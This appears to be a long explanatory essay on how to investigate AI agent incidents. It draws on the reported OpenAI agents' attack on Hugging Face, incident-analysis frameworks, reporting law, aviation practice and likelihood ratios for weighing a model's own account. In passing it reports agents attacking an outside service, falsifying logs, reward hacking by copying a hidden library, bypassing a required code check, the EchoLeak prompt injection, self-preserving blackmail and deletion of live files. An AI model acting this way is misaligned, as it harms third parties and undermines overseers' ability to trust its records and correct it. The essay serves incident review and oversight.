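The investigators relied on traces written at the time, which is a much sounder method than asking an agent why it had attacked Hugging Face and accepting its answer. But they mostly read about those traces in a language model's summaries, and a summary can be plausible without being faithful to its source. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators say that in practice they had to defer to it "to a substantial extent". They knew Sol was unreliable, just as the students in Skitka's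 flight simulator knew their computer aid was. But the students could have checked a gauge, while checking one of Sol's claims could mean searching a transcript several million tokens long.

This problem affects some findings more than others. A reader that is biased in an agent's favor can still correctly report that the agent's goal was to understand the scorer, because the agent stated that goal. It is less likely to notice when the agent is deceiving someone. The finding that agents only rarely tried to evade detection by humans is therefore weaker than the finding about the scorer, because it depends on the reader recognizing deception, and the reader had already played down one clear case. OpenAI's report also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, but OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion and says it also used its own models in parts of its investigation.

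Summaries of the results can leave out the caveats. A shorter summary by Greenblatt (2026), with the same title as the full report, says "We analyzed agents' reasons for joining the attack" and names learning about the scorer as the most common reason. It does not mention that Sol assigned the labels or that nobody had inspected them in detail. Someone who reads only the summary would naturally assume that three experts had themselves judged the agents' motives.

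Outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the traces, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 in the original wording. They paraphrased others and marked the phrases they were unsure about. Much of the public evidence on motive consists of human paraphrases of passages that an AI had selected.

### Checking the records

During their second visit, the investigators tested whether they had enough of the evidence. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the roughly 285 transcripts they had for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators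 back to work with a more complete collection.

Using the final set of transcripts, an analysis agent found the exact command that wrote each of 93 messages in a sample of 100. It identified the likely source of six more and could not explain the last one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. One miss in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a figure slightly below 95 per cent, but the collection was nearly complete either way. Because some transcripts had gaps or broke off early, the researchers estimate that they could see a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

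Sol did this work too, but a person can check it fairly easily by comparing the message with the command. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so to check the order of events, the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. Across about 139,000 test cases, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. A rough order is enough for the argument about motive, because the agents had generated flags more than two days before the main attack.

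These checks show that the investigators had most of the records and could put them in order, but not that Sol interpreted the records correctly. Nobody reports comparing Sol's labels with a hand-labelled sample of motives, which would have provided an error rate for the 60 per cent figure. Agents had also falsified some records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently in small and obvious tests, and the investigators could not rule out subtler cases.

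The two reports are hard to reconcile on this last point. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, yet the investigators found altered results in transcripts OpenAI had given them. The statements may refer to different logs, but neither report says so.

### What OpenAI's report adds about causes

A trace can record what an agent was trying to do, but it doesn't show how training made the agent likely to try it. OpenAI examined the main model's training and found that agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as evidence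 that training may have inadvertently strengthened some of the behaviour behind the incident.

OpenAI's own decisions also contributed. According to its report, an alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, a different run led to the Hugging Face attack. Reading the agents' traces would not explain the June advice, because the people who gave it were not in the transcripts. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, and dated the start of the behaviour to May.

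Wijk and colleagues did not check any of this. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement with the company excluded how the behaviour arose in training from their investigation.

### Arguments over scope and access

The agreement set seven questions, six of which resemble ones METR had earlier proposed for independent investigations. They cover the models and their instructions, what the agents did, their reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI also chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, although its systems remained compromised after that. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs.

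On publication day, Forlini (2026) used the headline of *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* to draw attention to what OpenAI still had not disclosed. A more specific objection to the investigation's scope is that studying the agents' reasoning can explain why they tried to attack Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI's systems allowed it or why earlier warnings did not stop the tests. Readers who take the investigation for a full account of the incident could blame the agents too much, as an operator might after hearing "I panicked".

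OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, and it removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. Its comments led to corrections and to changes in structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. In the PDF edition, Wijk and colleagues describe Greenblatt as contracting with METR, so the investigators were closer to a single team than to two organisations checking each other.

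The investigators defend the arrangement by saying that OpenAI paid them nothing beyond the computing credit and agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms. A statement at the top of their report says that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. The company also invited them back twice and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. The investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent and argue that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI assistance.

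The investigators also disclose a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say in a footnote that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions but do not say which judgement calls were affected.

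## What incident reviews should collect and how they should weigh a model's account

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could study the agents' reasoning because OpenAI had saved the transcripts and agreed to share them. Reviewers of ordinary failures often have much less evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) works out which records reviewers need by starting from the kinds of cause an incident could have.

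### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues divide causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are choices that developers made in training and building the agent, including its standing instructions and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools). These stay the same across uses, so one fault can cause many similar incidents. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as a vague request or a tool with more access than the task requires. Cognitive errors occur when the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, makes a bad decision or carries out a decision badly.

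| Kind of cause | In the deletion example | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The scaffolding passed on a deletion command without checking it | Scaffolding code and logs |
| Contextual factor | "Tidy the test folder" set no limits | The developer's prompt |
| Contextual factor | The agent had permission to delete live records | Permission settings |
| Contextual factor | The directory listing did not mark links | Tool output, a snapshot of the file system |
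| Cognitive error | The agent took accounts_copy for a leftover duplicate | Reasoning trace, repeated runs |

"I panicked and deleted the files" is about how the agent handled the task, so it draws attention to only the last row of the table. The PocketOS confession likewise focused on the agent's own conduct and left out the access token's wide permissions. But Ezell and colleagues regard cognitive errors as the end of a chain that system and contextual factors set in motion. They define these errors as observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming a human-like mental state. Under this definition, a review can record "the agent treated a link as a folder" as a cognitive error without claiming that the agent panicked.

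Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of information that a review might use. Thirteen are relevant only to system or contextual factors. The other five, which include reasoning traces and access to the model, can help reviewers identify all three kinds of cause. The list has no separate entry for an agent's answers to questions asked after the incident.

They also ask developers to keep a description of what the agent was probably trying to achieve with each tool call, which could still let such answers into the log. The description is an interpretation, but a later reader may mistake it for an observation. This happens easily, as when Railway stated that the PocketOS agent "decided" deletion was a reasonable step. Putting the description in a separate field, with the name of the person or model that wrote it, would reduce the risk.

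Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data. Public information showed that Copilot's defences had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had failed to recognise them as malicious or recognised them and obeyed anyway. To tell which, investigators would need the model's inputs and its reasoning trace. The paper doesn't report an investigation that used the full set of records, so the framework remains a proposal.

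*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) adopts the three kinds of cause and adds the decisions of the organisation that deployed the agent, such as ignoring warnings from testing or using the agent for something it was not built to do. It proposes that insurers require a structured report on all of this before settling a major claim. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn that without logs, a claims adjuster has little beyond the policyholder's account. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and so has a commercial interest in these proposals, but insurers have a good reason to find the real cause because they also pay for the next incident.

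### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers will generally have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and less time for deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must also investigate, and they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This last rule matters because a hasty repair can destroy the conditions needed for a counterfactual test.

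Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Ezell and colleagues noted that the code's third draft called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but that the EU had not explained how to conduct that analysis. The final code of July 2025 kept both requirements. It calls for a description of the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failure of safeguards.

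A reasoning trace could count as an output that led to an incident, but an answer the model gives after the incident could not. The code doesn't draw this distinction, and a provider could quote the later answer in its root cause analysis as though it were a finding.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but need not include a root cause analysis.

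Most of the law's categories concern death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a deleted customer database would not normally qualify. One category comes close to requiring a judgment about motive. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law does not specify what evidence establishes deception, so a developer could give weight to a model's confession or denial.

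None of these rules addresses a model's own account of an incident. The United States also has no general federal duty to report incidents. In The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam complains that reporting incidents like the Hugging Face attack is still voluntary.

### METR's proposal for independent investigations

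On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. The paper recommends that companies record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with outside researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR divides the questions investigators would ask into two groups. The first group covers which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it tried to deceive people or would have gone further in other circumstances. The second covers root causes, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's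 planned fixes would address its cause.

To answer these questions, investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. They would also need to use automated classifiers to search the training data and see how often similar incidents had occurred in training. METR also suggests ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how that part affects behaviour. These are counterfactual tests that change the training data instead of the prompt, so they could test a cause that a model has no means of reporting.

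METR's own investigation at OpenAI fell short of this standard. It did not cover training, and the investigators couldn't run the main model, so they could answer many questions about behaviour but few about root causes. Senator Josh Hawley raised their inability to run the model in a letter described in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but the companies still largely decide what outsiders see. Arnold and Llerena, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that they would base it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents and can require aircraft operators to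 preserve wreckage and records.

### What aviation does with testimony

Air accident investigators interview surviving crew, but they check the crew's accounts against flight recorders and wreckage. In August 1988 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 crashed on take-off from Dallas/Fort Worth, killing 14 people. The pilots survived. On the cockpit voice recording, the first officer gave the correct reply when the checklist reached the wing flaps, which had to be extended for take-off. The wreckage showed that the flaps were not extended.

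The first officer's reply is more like a line in a reasoning trace than a later confession, because he gave it before the crash, when he had no accident to explain. It was still wrong about the aircraft. Beyond the crew's actions, the NTSB cited the failure of a system that should have warned them, and it criticised the airline's procedures and the regulator's oversight.

Ezell and colleagues take part of their approach from an aviation method that sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision, and the wider organisation. A pilot's statement that "I forgot the flaps" would fall under unsafe acts, and an investigator would still need to examine the other three levels.

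The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot can remember seeing or doing something that no instrument recorded, whereas a model questioned later works mainly from a transcript that the investigator can also read. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their commands, which a pilot cannot easily do with a flight recorder. On 6 October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as critical to security.

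Investigators are also prone to hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Fischhoff had people read about little-known historical events and estimate the chances of several outcomes. People who had learned which outcome occurred thought it had been more likely than people who hadn't, even when Fischhoff told them to answer as if they didn't know.

Knowing the outcome also affects how experts judge conduct. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in cases where a patient had been harmed. Some read that the injury was temporary, while others read the same case with a permanent injury. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

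In the deletion example, "accounts_copy looks like a leftover duplicate, remove it" sounds reckless to a developer who knows that four thousand live files are gone, but the same developer might have approved it an hour earlier. A reviewer could guard against this hindsight by giving colleagues the trace up to the command, without the outcome, and asking them what they expect to happen. The model's later explanation, "I should have checked," may likewise reflect the outcome rather than any doubt the agent had at the time.

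A review's method can also favour a single kind of cause. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight Swedish accident investigation manuals and argue that a manual's assumptions about how accidents happen guide what investigators look for, and so what they find and repair. If a review form begins with "Why did the agent do it?", its users will probably find a fault in the agent. In most accidents several conditions were necessary. In the deletion example, the files would have survived if the link, the permission or the command had been missing, so a review that looked for a single cause would stop too early.

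### How much an account is worth as evidence

A model's account supports a cause only if the model is more likely to give that account when the cause is real than when it is absent. The comparison is called a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the account if the cause is real ÷ chance of the account if the cause is absent

An investigator can use the ratio to update an earlier estimate, expressed as odds:

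new odds = earlier odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that something like panic caused the deletion, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Suppose also that agents say "I panicked" after 80 per cent of deletions caused by panic and 80 per cent of deletions with other causes. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them at 0.25. The developer's estimate should therefore stay at 20 per cent, however sincere the account sounds.

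If "I panicked" appears in the agents' accounts of only 20 per cent of the other deletions, the ratio is 4. The new odds are 0.25 × 4, or 1, which is a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose, for example, that panic caused 20 out of 100 deletions. "I panicked" appears in 16 of those 20 accounts and in 16 of the other 80. Half of the 32 accounts that include it are therefore wrong, even though it is four times as likely to appear when it is true.

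| "I panicked" when panic was the cause | "I panicked" when it was not | Ratio | A 20% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 20% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 80% | 4% | 20 | 83% |

These percentages are invented. The second row shows how an accusing question might make agents more likely to say "I panicked" whether or not they had. People who hear a confession tend to think about the first column, since an agent that had panicked might well say so. The second column matters just as much but is easier to overlook, because it concerns false confessions that nobody has heard.

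An investigator can estimate the second column by preparing a transcript in which a script issues the deletion command and no model has decided anything, then asking 50 fresh copies of the model why they deleted the files. If 40 of them answer that they panicked, the false-confession rate is about 80 per cent. Even an investigator who doesn't know how to make a model panic knows that the other percentage can't exceed 100, so the ratio can be no higher than 1.25, and a 20 per cent estimate could rise to 24 per cent at most.

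The limit is approximate, because a result of 40 out of 50 is also compatible with a true rate as low as 67 per cent, which would allow an estimate of 27 per cent. A scripted command is also only one of many situations in which panic is absent. The test is still easy to run, and it would show whether a particular model produces confessions this readily.

In METR's experiment with difficult clues, the model that read the traces flagged 99.3 per cent of attempts that had used a clue and 3.8 per cent of those that had not. The ratio of these rates is about 26, so a flag would raise a 20 per cent estimate that an attempt used a clue to 87 per cent. An investigator can't apply that ratio to an agent's later remark about its feelings, because it comes from a model's verdicts on traces from hard problems.

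A model's repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence. If five identical answers were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 4, together they would raise a 20 per cent estimate to 99.6 per cent. But the same model gives all five after reading the same transcript, so one misleading detail in it could produce them all.

### Checks that an investigator can run

Investigators should collect the records before anyone questions the agent. An agent that still has its tools may respond to an angry message by trying to repair the damage, which could overwrite evidence. The operator can stop the agent, withdraw its access and then copy the action log, the raw reasoning trace, the file system and the exact model version and settings. Trout and colleagues point out that a web page the agent read may since have changed or disappeared, so the review also needs a copy of its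 contents. Investigators can then ask their questions in copies of the saved conversation and leave the original unchanged.

They can then ask those copies questions that suggest opposite answers. They might ask 20 copies "Did the failing tests make you panic?", ask another 20 "You were calmly tidying up, weren't you?", and give a further 20 a neutral request to describe what led to the deletion. If most copies agree with whatever the question suggests, the account depends on the wording. If they keep to one explanation, the account is stable but may still be false. Claude's inaccurate account of adding by carrying the 1, for example, would probably pass this check.

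To check whether the agent's account contains anything an outsider could not have guessed, an investigator can give the transcript, without the agent's explanation, to a model that took no part in the incident and ask what probably happened. If that model also suggests panic, the agent's answer is not evidence that it has special access to its own workings. The agreement doesn't confirm the explanation either, because both models may have learned the same stories about people who delete files. Investigators also shouldn't rely on the outside model to decide what caused the incident. METR's chief scientist told The Indian Express that the AI analysis in the Hugging Face investigation was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

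Investigators can use a similar question to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic code check to a software library and save its changes. Errors already in the library blocked the model, and in 13 per cent of runs it bypassed the check, against its instructions. Its reasoning traces often included remarks about how much work fixing the errors would take.

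The researchers described the situation to the model in the third person and asked what should be done. It never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had probably not misunderstood the task. They also reduced the number of errors and found that the model cheated less often, as they would expect if it was avoiding work. They then gave it a chance to hide what it had done by choosing a narrow review, and it did not choose one more often after cheating. They concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence that it knowingly acted against the developer's wishes. They warn that the model might have recognised the last test as a test.

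The strongest check is to remove one suspected cause and run the agent again. In the post's example, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The prompt told it to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86 to 18 per cent. In related work by Macar and colleagues, sentences of self-preserving reasoning had a negligible effect on how often models blackmailed, even though self-preservation was the obvious motive. A motive that appears in a model's reasoning can therefore be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour.

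For another version of this check, Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompt on the underlying model without the scaffolding. If the fault disappears, the surrounding software probably contributed to it.

### Randomness, missing models and private data

Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, one rerun is weak evidence of what caused a failure. Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 24 of 30 runs with the failing tests and in 21 of 30 without them. The drop of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be chance. A drop from 24 to 6 would be convincing. Rare failures take far more runs to reproduce. If an agent deletes the folder in 1 per cent of runs, investigators have only a 26 per cent chance of seeing it happen in 30 runs, and they need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance.

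The original conditions may also be gone. A company can retire the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, and a newer version may behave differently. According to the Alignment Forum post, a faithful rerun needs at least the message history and snapshots of the file system. If the agent interacted with live outside services, investigators might also have to simulate those services' replies with another model.

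Privacy rules limit how much log data companies can keep, because logs contain customers' data and confidential code. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but under agreements with some customers, it stored nothing. The researchers suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report, giving investigators fuller records on request, and keeping logs for longer when agents handle money or other high-risk tasks. But redaction can remove details that investigators need, such as a folder's name.

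Deep investigations are also slow. METR expects a full one to take weeks or months, and Trout and colleagues think few insurance claims will be large enough to justify the most detailed work. But automated counterfactual tests of a single prompt are cheap enough that a small company could afford some. Legal risk may be a bigger obstacle than money. Trout and colleagues describe how firms facing lawsuits may bury findings that could serve as evidence of negligence. Such a firm could be more comfortable finding that the agent panicked than that the firm gave it permission to delete live records.

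### Using an account as a lead

Investigators who ignored everything a model wrote about itself would lose useful ideas. The Alignment Forum post argues that a reasoning trace would not be enough even if it let investigators answer any yes-or-no question correctly, because they also need it to suggest which questions to ask.

Reviewers may need to ask questions that seem strange at first. In one example from the post, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated web search results after researchers had inserted false and defamatory material about Anthropic into the real ones. This looked like deception to protect the company. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had treated the material as an attack and ignored it, as it had been trained to do. The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. The cases were selected to make that point, so they don't show how often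 suspicion is justified.

An account can be a good lead even if its likelihood ratio is 1, meaning the model would be just as likely to give it if it were false. It is useful as a lead if it points to something that the investigator had not considered and can easily check. The Replit agent's remark that it had seen an empty database met both conditions. "I panicked" meets neither very well, though it might prompt someone to rerun the task without the failing tests.

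Even when investigators treat a model's explanation as a lead, a vivid one can distract them from other possible causes. They can reduce this risk by listing possible causes before they read the explanation, and by asking the model for evidence for and against each one. If the explanation goes into the report, it belongs with the other hypotheses, alongside the exact question that prompted it and the result of any test.
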